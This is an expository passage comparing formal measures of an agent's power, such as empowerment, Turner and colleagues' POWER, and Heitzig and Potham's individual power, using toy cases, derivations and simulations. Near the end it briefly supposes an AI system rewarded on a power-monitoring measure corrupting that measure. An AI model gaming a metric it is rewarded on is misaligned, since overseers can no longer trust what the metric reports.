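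Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, study robots in a continuous world without chance, where the usual definition gives infinity. They add a little noise of fixed size, which makes the second term a constant, and drop that term because it doesn't affect which states score highest. This leaves the logarithm of the volume of states that the robot can reach without a collision. They multiply a robot's ordinary reward for approaching its target by a version of this quantity, so that the robot avoids positions with little room to manoeuvre. On 100 simulated maps, a drone trained in the ordinary way succeeded 82% of the time, while drones trained with the new reward succeeded 89% to 99% of the time and took slightly longer. Daubt and Redder did not run significance tests or compare their method with other safety methods.

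The definition is sound for a deterministic robot. Daubt and Redder add that the method "naturally extends to stochastic systems", because it needs only a simulator that can produce sample runs. But their derivation doesn't support this when the noise varies from state to state, because the term they dropped is then no longer constant. Suppose a drone can reach any point within 1 metre, and random gusts can push it up to another metre in any direction. Its possible positions now fill a circle with twice the radius and four times the area, so the score rises by 2 bits, although the drone has less control than it had without the gusts. Near a wall the error may be smaller, because some gusts cause collisions, which reduce the score.

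Both methods could restore the missing penalty by simulating each sampled sequence of actions several times, estimating the spread from the differences between runs of the same sequence, and subtracting it. This multiplies the number of simulations, which both methods were designed largely to keep small.

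## The chance of attaining each of many goals

Channel capacity gives Bob's two levers the same score as a choice between ball 7 and ball 8, although Bob can't be sure of getting any particular ball. Telling the two situations apart requires considering what the agent might want. Turner and colleagues start from what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A measure based on this view scores how well the agent could do on each goal and combines the scores. An unreliable route to a goal lowers the agent's score on that goal.

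### POWER, the average best value

Turner and colleagues represent a goal by a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value *V\*ᵣ(s, γ)* is the most reward that any policy can expect to collect from state *s*, with later rewards discounted by γ. Their measure, POWER, is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

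The average is over a distribution 𝒟 of reward functions, which represents the range of goals. Turner and colleagues subtract *R(s)* because the agent is already in state *s* and has no control over that. The remaining steps have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the total weight 1, so POWER is an average reward per step.

POWER can't exceed the highest reward available, averaged over reward functions. It reaches this maximum if the agent can get to every state in one step with certainty and stay there. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move in either direction between two states in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. Such moves therefore hardly change the POWER of a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1.

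In the test cases, the agent stays permanently in whichever outcome it gets, and the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The discount factor then cancels, and POWER is the average reward from the best button.

This average equals the chance that the right-hand door was optimal when the alternative was a sure fifth outcome, because the fifth outcome's reward was also uniform. POWER is therefore 0.8 for the four sure buttons, 0.76 for the noisy buttons, 2/3 for the overlapping buttons and 0.5 for the random draw.

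The figure for the two coin tosses, 37/60, comes from a longer calculation. The midpoint of two uniform rewards is below *x* with probability 2*x*² if *x* is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − 2(1 − *x*)² above that. The agent takes the larger of two such midpoints, and both are below *x* with the square of this probability. The average is therefore

$$1 - \int_0^{1/2} 4x^4\,dx - \int_{1/2}^1 \left(1 - 2(1-x)^2\right)^2 dx = 1 - \frac{1}{40} - \frac{43}{120} = \frac{37}{60} \approx 0.617$$

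An agent with no choice scores 0.5, whether its one action always gives A or gives one of a million balls at random. The passenger on the locked train has only one policy, so she also scores 0.5. POWER falls smoothly as control gets worse. If the noisy buttons fail with probability *e*, the score is 0.8 − 0.4*e*, which reaches 0.5 at a failure rate of 75%.

However, the scale is compressed at the top. With uniform rewards, a choice among *N* sure outcomes scores *N*/(*N* + 1), which is 0.67 for two outcomes, 0.9 for nine and 0.999999 for Ann's million balls.

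### Turner and colleagues' case against empowerment

Empowerment is based on the agent's state a fixed number of steps ahead, and Turner and colleagues object that this number is arbitrary. Changing it can completely change the result. For example, an agent might have to move at every step between a hall and one of two side rooms. From the hall, it can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit, but it is always back in the hall after an even number, which gives 0 bits. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as the horizon grows, whereas POWER settles at about 0.58 with uniform rewards.

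Their other objection is that empowerment ignores how choices at different times combine. Suppose a traveller visits one of two towns today and settles in one of two cities tomorrow. In one country, each town has a road to only one city, and the two roads lead to different cities. In another country, each town has roads to both cities. Empowerment is 1 bit in both countries, over either one step or two. But a traveller who wants to see the northern town and live in the southern city may be unable to do both in the country with fewer roads. At γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in that country and 0.667 in the other.

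Turner and colleagues concede that one could repair empowerment by measuring information about the whole sequence of states instead of a single later state. Both objections also arise even when outcomes involve no randomness, so they don't show that POWER handles unreliable outcomes better.

### Which rewards to average over

POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward is for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

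Less extreme distributions can also change the comparison. Suppose that one of the four outcomes, chosen uniformly at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. POWER is then the average, over the four outcomes, of the highest probability with which the agent can attain each one.

| Case | POWER, uniform rewards | POWER, one outcome rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 0.80 | 1 |
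| Random draw | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Noisy buttons | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Two coin tosses | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Overlapping buttons | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The overlapping buttons now tie with the two coin tosses, because an agent that cares about only one outcome gains nothing from having more pairs of outcomes to choose from.

Turner and colleagues reply by comparing states over all rearrangements of the rewards, as in their theorem on optimal policies. One state has at least as much POWER as another for "most" distributions if, whatever the starting distribution, it comes out ahead in at least as many rearrangements as it comes out behind. This works when one state's options contain a copy of the other's, but it can't rank the noisy buttons against the two coin tosses. In every rearrangement of the rewards 10, 0, 0 and 0, the noisy buttons give 9 and the coin tosses give 5. In every rearrangement of 10, 9.9,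 9.9 and 0, the noisy buttons give 9.66 and the coin tosses give at least 9.9. An agent that mainly wants to avoid one outcome is better off with the coin tosses, since it can rule that outcome out.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* compares power without using goals. It describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes and sets of outcomes. In the most minimal sense, an agent gains power when the set of probability distributions it can bring about grows. If agents can randomize their choices, the resulting ordering is the same as the one by imitation, so it also leaves the noisy buttons and the two coin tosses unranked. POWER never contradicts this ordering, because adding options to a set cannot make its best option worse under any reward function.

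### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure for AI systems that are meant to protect and increase people's power without knowing what those people want. They revised it a year later. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a goal as a set of states, and the agent attains the goal by entering one of them. The agent's capability for a goal *g* is

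$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the process ends in } s \text{ and } s \text{ is not in } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[C^g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *s*′ is the next state. This is the discounted probability of attaining the goal. For an agent that always chooses well, it is the discounted reachability that Krakovna and colleagues use. Heitzig and Potham prefer to calculate it from a model of how people behave, so it can take their mistakes into account. Individual power then combines the capabilities into one number:

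$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The reliability exponent ζ determines how heavily the measure discounts uncertain goals. If the goals are the four outcomes A, B, C and D, and the single step isn't discounted, the scores in bits are as follows.

| Case | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 | Exponent 2, starting state also a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 2 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Random draw | 0 | −2 | 0.32 |
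| Noisy buttons | 1.85 | 1.70 | 2.08 |
| Two coin tosses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlapping buttons | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With an exponent of 2, each of the four goals in the random draw contributes 1/16, so the sum is 1/4 and its base-2 logarithm is −2. With the noisy buttons, each goal contributes 0.81, so the sum is 3.24.

### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms, four of which determine its general shape. The score depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. It rises continuously with the agent's capability for each goal. If the agent is equally capable of attaining a goal in two situations, that goal doesn't affect which situation scores higher. Adding a goal that the agent can't attain doesn't change the score. Together, these four axioms imply that the score is an increasing function of the sum of *f(C)*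 over all goals, for some increasing function *f*.

The reliability preference requires that power increase when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. If an agent has a 40% chance at one goal and 60% at another, changing these to 30% and 70% must raise its power score. This reverses a standard principle in welfare economics, that a transfer from rich to poor is an improvement. The preference implies that *f* is strictly convex, so equal gains in capability add more to the score when capability is already high.

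Another axiom, delay invariance, requires that multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as a delay does, not change which of two situations scores higher. Because some capabilities may be zero, only *f(C)* = *C*^ζ (up to a constant factor) satisfies this. The reliability preference requires *f* to be convex, so ζ must be above 1. Without that preference, any positive exponent would be allowed.

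The last axiom is that power adds across independent situations. If someone plays two unrelated games and wants one result in each, the capability for the pair is the product of the two capabilities. The sum over all pairs is then the product of the two sums, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. For example, if each of two rooms has four buttons that always work, the total power is 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

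The axioms do not fully determine how to measure capability. Heitzig and Potham prove only that capability must depend on an average of some increasing function of later capabilities. They choose the simplest such form, the discounted average, and call this a "pragmatic choice".

### An average over all thresholds

Individual power is closely related to the threshold count, which includes an outcome if the agent can reach it with probability *p* or more. An outcome with best attainment probability *q* passes every cut-off up to *q*. If we average the count over all cut-offs from 0 to 1, each outcome therefore adds exactly *q*. This gives the sum in individual power at exponent 1, when the goals are the outcomes. For higher exponents, we give strict cut-offs more weight:

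$$\int_0^1 \zeta p^{\zeta - 1}\, N_p \, dp = \sum_g q_g^{\zeta}$$

At exponent 2, a cut-off of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one of 0.1. As the exponent grows, nearly all the weight moves to cut-offs near 1, and the sum approaches the number of outcomes the agent can attain for sure.

For the noisy buttons, the threshold count is 4 for cut-offs up to 0.9 and 0 for higher ones. The even average is 3.6, and the average at exponent 2 is 3.24, as in the sum above. If the buttons work 89 times in 100 instead of 90, individual power falls only from 1.70 to 1.66 bits, but the threshold count at 0.9 falls from 4 to 0.

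Choosing an exponent is also a way of guessing the stakes when nobody knows what the agent will want, because the right cut-off depends on how bad a failure is relative to how good a success is. An exponent of 1 spreads the cut-off evenly between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/2. With an exponent of 2 the average is 2/3, which is the right cut-off when a failure is twice as bad as a success is good.

### Why it is at least as large as empowerment

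Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power at exponent 1 is at least as large as empowerment if the agent chooses once, chooses perfectly, and has the single outcomes as its goals. They divide each outcome's best attainment probability by the sum of these probabilities, *Z*, to get a reference distribution over outcomes. No button can give an outcome more than *Z* times its reference probability. Each button's outcome distribution therefore differs from the reference by at most log₂ *Z* bits, and log₂ *Z* is the agent's individual power.

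The information that the agent conveys is the average difference between each button's distribution of outcomes and the overall mix. Replacing the overall mix with any other distribution can only increase this average, so the information is also at most log₂ *Z*.

The two measures are equal in four of the test cases. They differ for the noisy buttons, where individual power is 1.85 bits and empowerment is 1.37. The gap is much larger for Ann's jamming machine, which gives her the ball she chooses one time in 20 and otherwise nothing. Its empowerment is about 1 bit, but its individual power at exponent 1 is 15.6 bits, because a million small chances add up to about 50,000. Even at exponent 2, its individual power is 11.3 bits, the same as a free choice among 2,500 sure outcomes.

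*Lower Bounds on the Bayesian Risk via Information Measures* (2023) identifies the formula at exponent 1 as the maximal leakage from an input to an output, a measure used in information security. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise someone's chance of guessing a secret behind the input. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) proves that it is between zero and the logarithm of the number of outputs. With the noisy buttons, seeing the outcome raises the friend's chance of guessing the button from 0.25 to 0.9. This factor of 3.6 equals the sum of the agent's chances of getting each outcome.

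For exponents above 1, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar inequality for a version of empowerment that subtracts the spread a second time:

$$I(s) \ge \max_{\pi}\left[\, I(A;S) - (\zeta - 1)\, H(S \mid A)\,\right]$$

On the left, *I(s)* is individual power, and *I(A;S)* is the information the outcome carries about the action. At exponent 2, the right-hand side is 2 bits for the four sure buttons, −2 for the random draw, 0.75 for the noisy buttons and 0 for the other two cases. Individual power equals the right-hand side in every case except the noisy buttons. The inequality thus shows that the higher exponent penalises spread even when the outcomes reveal exactly which button the agent pressed, as they do with the two coin tosses.

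Both inequalities apply to a single choice, and Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar ones hold over several steps. The inequalities can also fail for an agent that makes mistakes, because individual power accounts for those mistakes and empowerment doesn't.

### The coverage condition and the choice of 2

In the 2025 version, a score can be negative. Bob, with his lever and a million balls, scores about −20 bits at exponent 2. The 2026 version prevents this by adding a coverage condition, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The agent's current state therefore belongs to a goal that the agent has already attained. That goal has a capability of 1, so the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least 0. The derivation also uses the condition to guarantee that at least one capability is above zero.

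The goals A, B, C and D don't meet this condition because the agent doesn't start in any of them. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their comparison with empowerment doesn't meet it either, for the same reason. If we add the starting state as a fifth goal, the scores rise to the values in the last column of the table. Adding a goal can only increase individual power, so the inequality with empowerment still holds.

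But the coverage condition undermines Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting the exponent ζ to 2. They consider an agent whose goals divide the possible outcomes into *k* groups. The agent scores log₂ *k* if it can bring about any group for sure, 0 if one group always occurs whatever it does, and (1 − ζ) log₂ *k* if each group occurs with probability 1/*k* whatever it does. They interpret the last case as one where "nature" has all the power and the agent has none. They suggest that the score should then be as far below 0 as it is above 0 for an all-powerful agent, which makes ζ equal to 2. But no score can be below 0 under the coverage condition, so no exponent can produce this symmetry.

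They give two other reasons for choosing an exponent of 2. It gives the version of empowerment in the inequality a particularly simple form, and it makes individual power closely related to collision entropy. When an agent has only one action and the goals are outcomes, individual power is the logarithm of the chance that two independent trials give the same outcome. These properties make 2 convenient, but they don't show that it gives a better measure of power than 1.5 or 3.

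When a measure of power raises the chance of attaining each goal to an exponent and adds up the results, the choice of exponent can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of attaining each of ten goals, and another can attain any of three goals for sure. With an exponent of 1, the first agent scores 5 and the second scores 3. With an exponent of 2, the first scores 2.5 and the second still scores 3. They tie at an exponent of about 1.74. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) allows any exponent of 1 or more, and describes small exponents as favouring breadth and large ones as favouring peak capability.

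Experiments haven't settled the matter. In all five training runs in the 2025 paper, a simulated robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham used an exponent of 2 throughout, so the result doesn't show how other exponents would have changed the robot's behaviour.

### Who chooses the goals

The set of goals matters at least as much as the exponent. Individual power gives every goal the same weight, so listing many variations of one kind of goal increases that kind's influence. Heitzig and Potham warn that this allows distortion and even manipulation. They discuss avoiding a separate choice of goals by counting every state as a goal, which is possible if the world model is a branching tree.

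Treating each state as a goal makes the score depend on how finely the model divides the world. If the delivery robot always stops in a random corner of the kitchen, listing the four corners separately reduces the kitchen's contribution from 1 to 1/4 at exponent 2 but leaves it at 1 at exponent 1. Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that goals consisting of single states "would not behave well" when someone refines the model. Modeling the world as a branching tree, with a separate state for each possible history, can also inflate the score. For the prisoner who can press either of two useless buttons ten times, the tree has 2,047 states, including the start, and he scores 11 bits without discounting.

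If the goals are the six possible pairs of outcomes, the overlapping buttons score 2.17 bits at exponent 2 and the two coin tosses score only 1.58, because the overlapping buttons let the agent choose among more pairs. But an agent whose only button always gives A also scores 1.58, even though it has no choice, because A belongs to three of the pairs.

Individual power counts goals that would have been reached anyway, so an agent with no choices can score high in an eventful world. If each of the ten stations is a goal, the passenger on the locked train scores about 3.2 bits at exponent 2 and γ = 0.99. The agent with four sure buttons scores 2.3 bits, even when the starting state also counts as a goal. Counting only final outcomes as goals lowers the passenger's score to 0, but it also leaves out any power an agent has over what happens along the way.

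### Whether risk aversion belongs in a measure of power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) describe an exponent above 1 as "risk aversion or a preference for reliability". They compare the exponent to rank-dependent utility theory, an economic theory in which people's choices reflect distorted probabilities. To justify it, they give the example of a choice between two certain outcomes, which they say should count as more power than a choice between two coin tosses.

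That judgement doesn't require risk aversion. POWER uses ordinary expected values, and with uniform rewards it is 0.667 for the two certain outcomes and 0.617 for the two coin tosses. A coin toss is worse because it mixes the outcome the agent prefers with one it likes less. But the two choices tie on average if the agent cares about only one of the four outcomes, equally likely to be any of them, whether it wants to reach or avoid that outcome. If it wants to reach it, it is hard to see why the certain outcomes should score higher, since they guarantee two of the possible goals and give no chance of the other two.

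Reliability matters more when an agent's plans depend on several things going right. If an agent must succeed on two independent occasions, each with probability *q*, its chance of succeeding on both is *q*². This gives exponent 2 a natural interpretation, but the exponent would be 5 for a plan with five such steps and 1 for a plan with a single step.

Heitzig and Potham also have a practical reason to prefer a higher exponent, which is that it encourages AI systems to reduce uncertainty for people, as they want. But a higher exponent rewards reducing uncertainty even when the person gains no control. Suppose a robot rigs Bob's machine so that it always gives him ball 7. Bob still has only one lever and no say in which ball he gets, but at exponent 2, with the balls as goals, his score rises from −20 bits to 0. If the starting state is included, his score rises from almost 0 to 1. At exponent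 1, with only the balls as goals, his score stays at 0.

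## Whether the measures agree when outcomes are random

When an agent makes one choice among guaranteed outcomes, capacity, individual power, POWER and the two counts all rise with the number of outcomes, so they rank agents the same way. When chance affects the outcomes, the ranking depends on the measure.

The table gives the scores for the five test cases, using the four outcomes as the goals for individual power. The last two rows show agents with one and two sure buttons for comparison.

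| Case | Count | Count at 0.9 | Capacity (bits) | Individual power, exponent 1 | Individual power, exponent 2 | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sure buttons | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Random draw | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.50 |
| Noisy buttons | 4 | 4 | 1.37 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 0.76 |
| Two coin tosses | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Overlapping buttons | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| *One sure button* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
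| *Two sure buttons* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Only the raw count gives the random draw the same score as the four sure buttons, and only POWER gives the two coin tosses a different score from the overlapping buttons. The measures differ most on the two coin tosses. Capacity and individual power at exponent 1 score them the same as two sure buttons. Individual power at exponent 2 scores them the same as one sure button, which gives the agent no choice. POWER scores them in between.

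The measures also differ in how much failure lowers an agent's score. Suppose an agent can replace four unreliable buttons with two that always work. When the four fail 10% of the time, they score higher than the two on every measure. As their failure rate rises, the two reliable buttons eventually score higher on every measure except the raw count.

| Measure | Failure rate above which two sure buttons score higher |
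|---|---|
| Count at 0.9 | 10% |
| Capacity | 19% |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 29% |
| POWER, uniform rewards | 33% |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 50% |
| Raw count | never |

Capacity is stricter here than individual power at exponent 2, even though that exponent is supposed to reward reliability. This is because a noisy button fails by producing another button's outcome, and capacity falls steeply with this kind of overlap. If a failed press instead gives nothing, capacity rises to 50%, while the figures for individual power stay the same.

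### Should spread count against an agent?

The two coin tosses have spread but no overlap, so they show the effect of the spread penalty on its own. Taking away one button gives an argument against the penalty. The agent then has a single coin toss, which scores 0 bits by capacity and −1 bit by individual power at exponent 2. Giving the button back adds exactly 1 bit to either score, just as adding a second sure button to the first does. The two measures therefore give the choice the same value. They differ for an agent with no choice, which scores 1 bit lower by individual power at exponent 2 merely because its one result is random. The cases of luck from philosophy suggested that such an agent should score the same whether its result is random or certain.

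The argument for the penalty is that agents usually want particular outcomes. Suppose the left button books a flight to Paris that lands at one of the city's two airports at random, and the right button does the same for London. Few travellers would feel that the random choice of airport took away much of their power. Suppose instead that the left button sends the traveller to Paris or Tokyo at random, and the right button to London or Lima. The probabilities are the same, and a friend who hears where the traveller landed can still tell which button the traveller pressed. But a traveller with a meeting in Tokyo now has only an even chance of attending it.

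POWER can capture this difference through correlations between the rewards. If A and B always have the same reward, and so do C and D, the two coin tosses are as good as two buttons with certain outcomes, and POWER is 0.667. If the rewards are independent, POWER is 0.617. If the reward for B is always 1 minus the reward for A, and likewise for C and D, each toss is worth exactly 0.5, so POWER is 0.5, the same as for an agent with no choice. In all three cases, capacity is 1 bit and individual power at exponent 2, with the single outcomes as goals, is 0.

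So the probabilities alone don't settle which measure is better. Spread is bad for an agent when the agent cares which result comes up. Ignoring spread understates this harm for the traveller to Tokyo, and a fixed penalty for each bit of spread overstates it for the traveller to Paris.

### A coin nobody cares about

The fixed penalty is a bigger problem when a description of the world includes irrelevant details. Suppose the agent has the four sure buttons, and someone tosses a fair coin in the next room after each press. The coin doesn't change the agent's control, but if the state records it, there are eight outcomes, such as "A and heads", and each button gives two of them with probability 0.5 each.

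| Measure | Four sure buttons | With the coin in the state | With goals that ignore the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Count at 0.9 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Capacity (bits) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The coin changes neither capacity nor individual power at exponent 1, because it spreads each button's results over more outcomes without making any two buttons share one. For individual power, the probabilities for each button add up to 1 however finely we divide its results, so the sum over all goals is the number of buttons.

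At exponent 2, a coin flip that splits a certain outcome into two equally likely ones replaces 1 with 0.25 + 0.25 in the sum, which lowers the score by one bit. Each further coin lowers it by another bit. Ten coins take the score from 2 bits to −8 bits, and any real room contains far more than ten random details. Adding the starting state as a goal, as the coverage condition requires, raises the −8 only to 0.006 bits.

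The last column shows the effect of grouping outcomes that differ only in the coin flip. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, so "A, whichever way the coin lands" can be one goal. The agent attains it with certainty, and their score returns to 2 bits. The same grouping also corrects both counts, and POWER returns to 0.80 if the rewards don't depend on the coin.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the sets, and the choice can change the result. Take the two coin tosses at exponent 2. If the goals are "A or B" and "C or D", the agent can attain either for certain and scores 1 bit. If the goals are "A or C" and "B or D", it attains each with probability 0.5 whatever it does, and scores −1 bit. If the goals are the four single outcomes, it scores 0 bits.

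Using every possible group of outcomes avoids having to choose which groups to count, but an irrelevant coin flip still changes the score. For the four buttons with certain outcomes, this method raises the score to 3.8 bits, because the agent controls 14 groups. Adding the coin doubles the score to 7.6 bits, because eight outcomes form many more groups than four. Under Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which makes each state a goal, the coin again lowers the score, from 2.32 to 1.58 bits, with the starting state included and no discounting.

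Capacity also depends on how outcomes are described, but in a simpler way. Merging outcomes can lower it but never raise it. Recording an extra detail is harmless if chance controls the detail, but can inflate capacity if the agent controls it and nobody cares about it.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig give an extreme example of useless control in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person stands in a hall with four doors. She has three moves and wants to enter one particular room. Beside her is a board of seven switches that don't help with any of her possible goals. A robot that doesn't know which room she wants either locks the doors and leaves the switches working, or freezes the switches and leaves the doors working.

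With the board, each move either flips one of the seven switches or does nothing. Three moves allow 8³ = 512 different histories, so the capacity is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. With the doors, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three moves, or stay in the hall. That makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her capacity would therefore lock all the doors. Adding switches or moves widens the gap without limit.

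The capacity here is for the whole history, but the problem remains if we measure only the final state, as the original definition of empowerment does. Three moves can produce 64 patterns of switches (6 bits), while the doors allow five final positions (2.3 bits).

The example shows that capacity can be high when an agent can attain none of its goals, but measures based on attainment can make the same mistake. Individual power avoids it here only because the list of goals includes the rooms and leaves out the switches. If every state were a goal, individual power would also be 6 bits for the board and 2.3 bits for the doors. And if she were a lighting engineer and the switches controlled the lights in a theatre, the board would give her real power. The disagreement between the measures is again about which differences matter.

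Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, capacity sets a minimum on how much an agent can gain by adapting to a reward it didn't know in advance, provided that the distribution of possible rewards favours no direction over another. Otherwise, a state with high capacity may allow no gain at all. In continuous worlds, capacity can be unlimited while the gain from adapting to a continuous reward is arbitrarily small. For instance, an agent that can set a dial anywhere within a millimetre, to a precision of a billionth of a millimetre, has about 30 bits of capacity. If its reward changes only slightly over a millimetre, it gains almost nothing from being able to choose the setting.

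### From attainment to capacity

There is still a connection that runs the other way. If an agent can attain its goals, it must have some capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an intermediate quantity that they call goal revelation, which is the information that everything that happens gives an observer about which goal the agent was pursuing. For a given state, their result is

$$\text{attainment floor} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{information from actions} \;\le\; \text{capacity}$$

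The second-to-last step holds because a goal can affect the outcome only through the agent's actions, so the outcome can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. The last step holds because capacity is the maximum over all ways of behaving, including the agent's actual behaviour.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal by looking at which goal came true. This requires that no two goals can come true together and that all *N* goals are equally likely. The observer is right at least as often as the agent succeeds. A standard result called Fano's inequality then gives the least information that allows guesses of that accuracy. If *I* is individual power and *c* = 2^*I*/*N*, which at exponent 1 is the average chance of success, the floor for *I* between 0 and log₂ *N* is

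$$B = c\,I - (1-c)\log_2 \frac{N-1}{N-2^{I}}$$

For the noisy buttons, *c* is 0.9 and individual power at exponent 1 is 1.85 bits, well above the capacity of 1.37. The chain still holds because it contains the floor, not individual power. Individual power here equals what a friend learns from a press that works. The floor also averages in the presses that mislead the friend, so it is 1.37 bits, equal to the capacity.

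The gap is much wider when success is rare. Ann's jamming machine has 15.6 bits of individual power at exponent 1, but its floor is 0.71 bits, below even the machine's capacity of about 1 bit. The floor is this low because it allows for failures that look like successes at some other goal, even though a jam is easy to recognise.

### The scrambled interface

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that the agent attains any of its goals. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one she pursues nine times in ten and otherwise fails in a way that reveals nothing. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues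 credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing a one-step version of the problem, in which randomly rearranging a user's key bindings leaves the mutual information between commands and results unchanged.

The swap doesn't change capacity, the threshold count or POWER either. All of these assume the best possible policy, and a person who knew about the swap would press the other button. Individual power reflects the harm only if we calculate it from what she would actually do, as Heitzig and Potham prefer.

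A second floor in the same paper works for goals that can come true together, and it is close to Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. It compares two rates: how often the goal that someone pursues comes true, *P*, and how often a goal picked at random would have come true anyway, *Q*. Goal revelation is at least

$$P \log_2 \frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\log_2 \frac{1-P}{1-Q}$$

For the passenger on the locked train, *P* and *Q* are both 1, and the floor is 0. For the noisy buttons, *P* is 0.9 and *Q* is 0.25, which again gives 1.37 bits. The formula is also positive when people do worse than chance, so one has to check that *P* is larger than *Q* before treating the result as good news. Both rates are averages that can be calculated from records of how people use a system, if the records show each person's goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the floor to monitor whether users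 of AI systems are losing power, but not to train those systems, because a system rewarded on the measurement would corrupt it.

### Agreement in random worlds

The toggle board and the scrambled interface are deliberate constructions, so they don't show how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated environments of 50 states each. In every state the agent takes one of eight actions, and one of five outcomes follows. The researchers drew each action's five outcome probabilities at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. The goals were the five outcomes, the agent always took the action most likely to produce its goal, and the exponent was 1.

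The chain of bounds held in all 50,000 states, as it must. Mean capacity was 0.585 bits, mean goal revelation 0.497 bits and the mean floor 0.274 bits. Mean individual power was 1.228 bits, more than twice the mean capacity. Full knowledge of the goal would have been 2.32 bits, about 1.82 bits more than mean goal revelation. Noise that made different actions hard to tell apart accounted for 1.687 bits of that gap, and states where one action was the best choice for two or more goals accounted for the other 0.138 bits.

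To see whether the measures put states in the same order, they calculated Kendall's tau within each environment. This is the share of pairs of states that two measures rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The mean tau was 0.75 for capacity and goal revelation, 0.62 for goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 for capacity and the floor. The floor always rises with individual power in these states, so the mean tau for capacity and individual power at exponent 1 is also 0.58, which means that the two rank about 79% of pairs the same way.

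The measures agreed less about the single best state. Capacity and goal revelation picked the same state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would pick the same one only 2% of the time, so this agreement is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they call it close to a coin flip. The state with the highest floor was still, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for capacity.

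The measures agreed less on larger problems. Tau between capacity and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that these figures probably overstate how well the measures would agree elsewhere. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and every action led where the agent expected. The simulation also had only one step, and its exponent of 1 left out the penalty for spread that separates the two coin tosses from two sure buttons. It therefore shows that capacity and attainment often agree when someone has already described the world in terms of what matters to the agent.

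### Which kind of control people choose

Experiments on people's preferences can test whether people care about the differences these measures capture, though they can't settle what power is. Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, asked 24 students to play slot machines in an imaginary casino. Each machine paid out blue, green or red tokens with fixed probabilities, which the students learned beforehand. In each of 36 rounds, each student chose between two rooms and then played six times on the two machines in the chosen room.

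The rooms differed in instrumental divergence, the average difference between the two machines' distributions of tokens. In some rooms both machines had the same probabilities, such as 0.7 for green and 0.3 for red, so it made no difference which one the student played. In others, both machines gave red with probability 0.3, but otherwise one gave green and the other gave blue. The divergence was 0 bits in the first kind of room and 0.7 bits in the second. These values are also the rooms' capacities. Every machine had the same spread, 0.88 bits.

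When the rooms had equal expected payouts, students chose the high-divergence room significantly more often than chance (*t*(23) = 5.00, *p* < 0.001), a large effect. They won nearly the same amount of imaginary money in the two kinds of room, $10.84 and $10.72.

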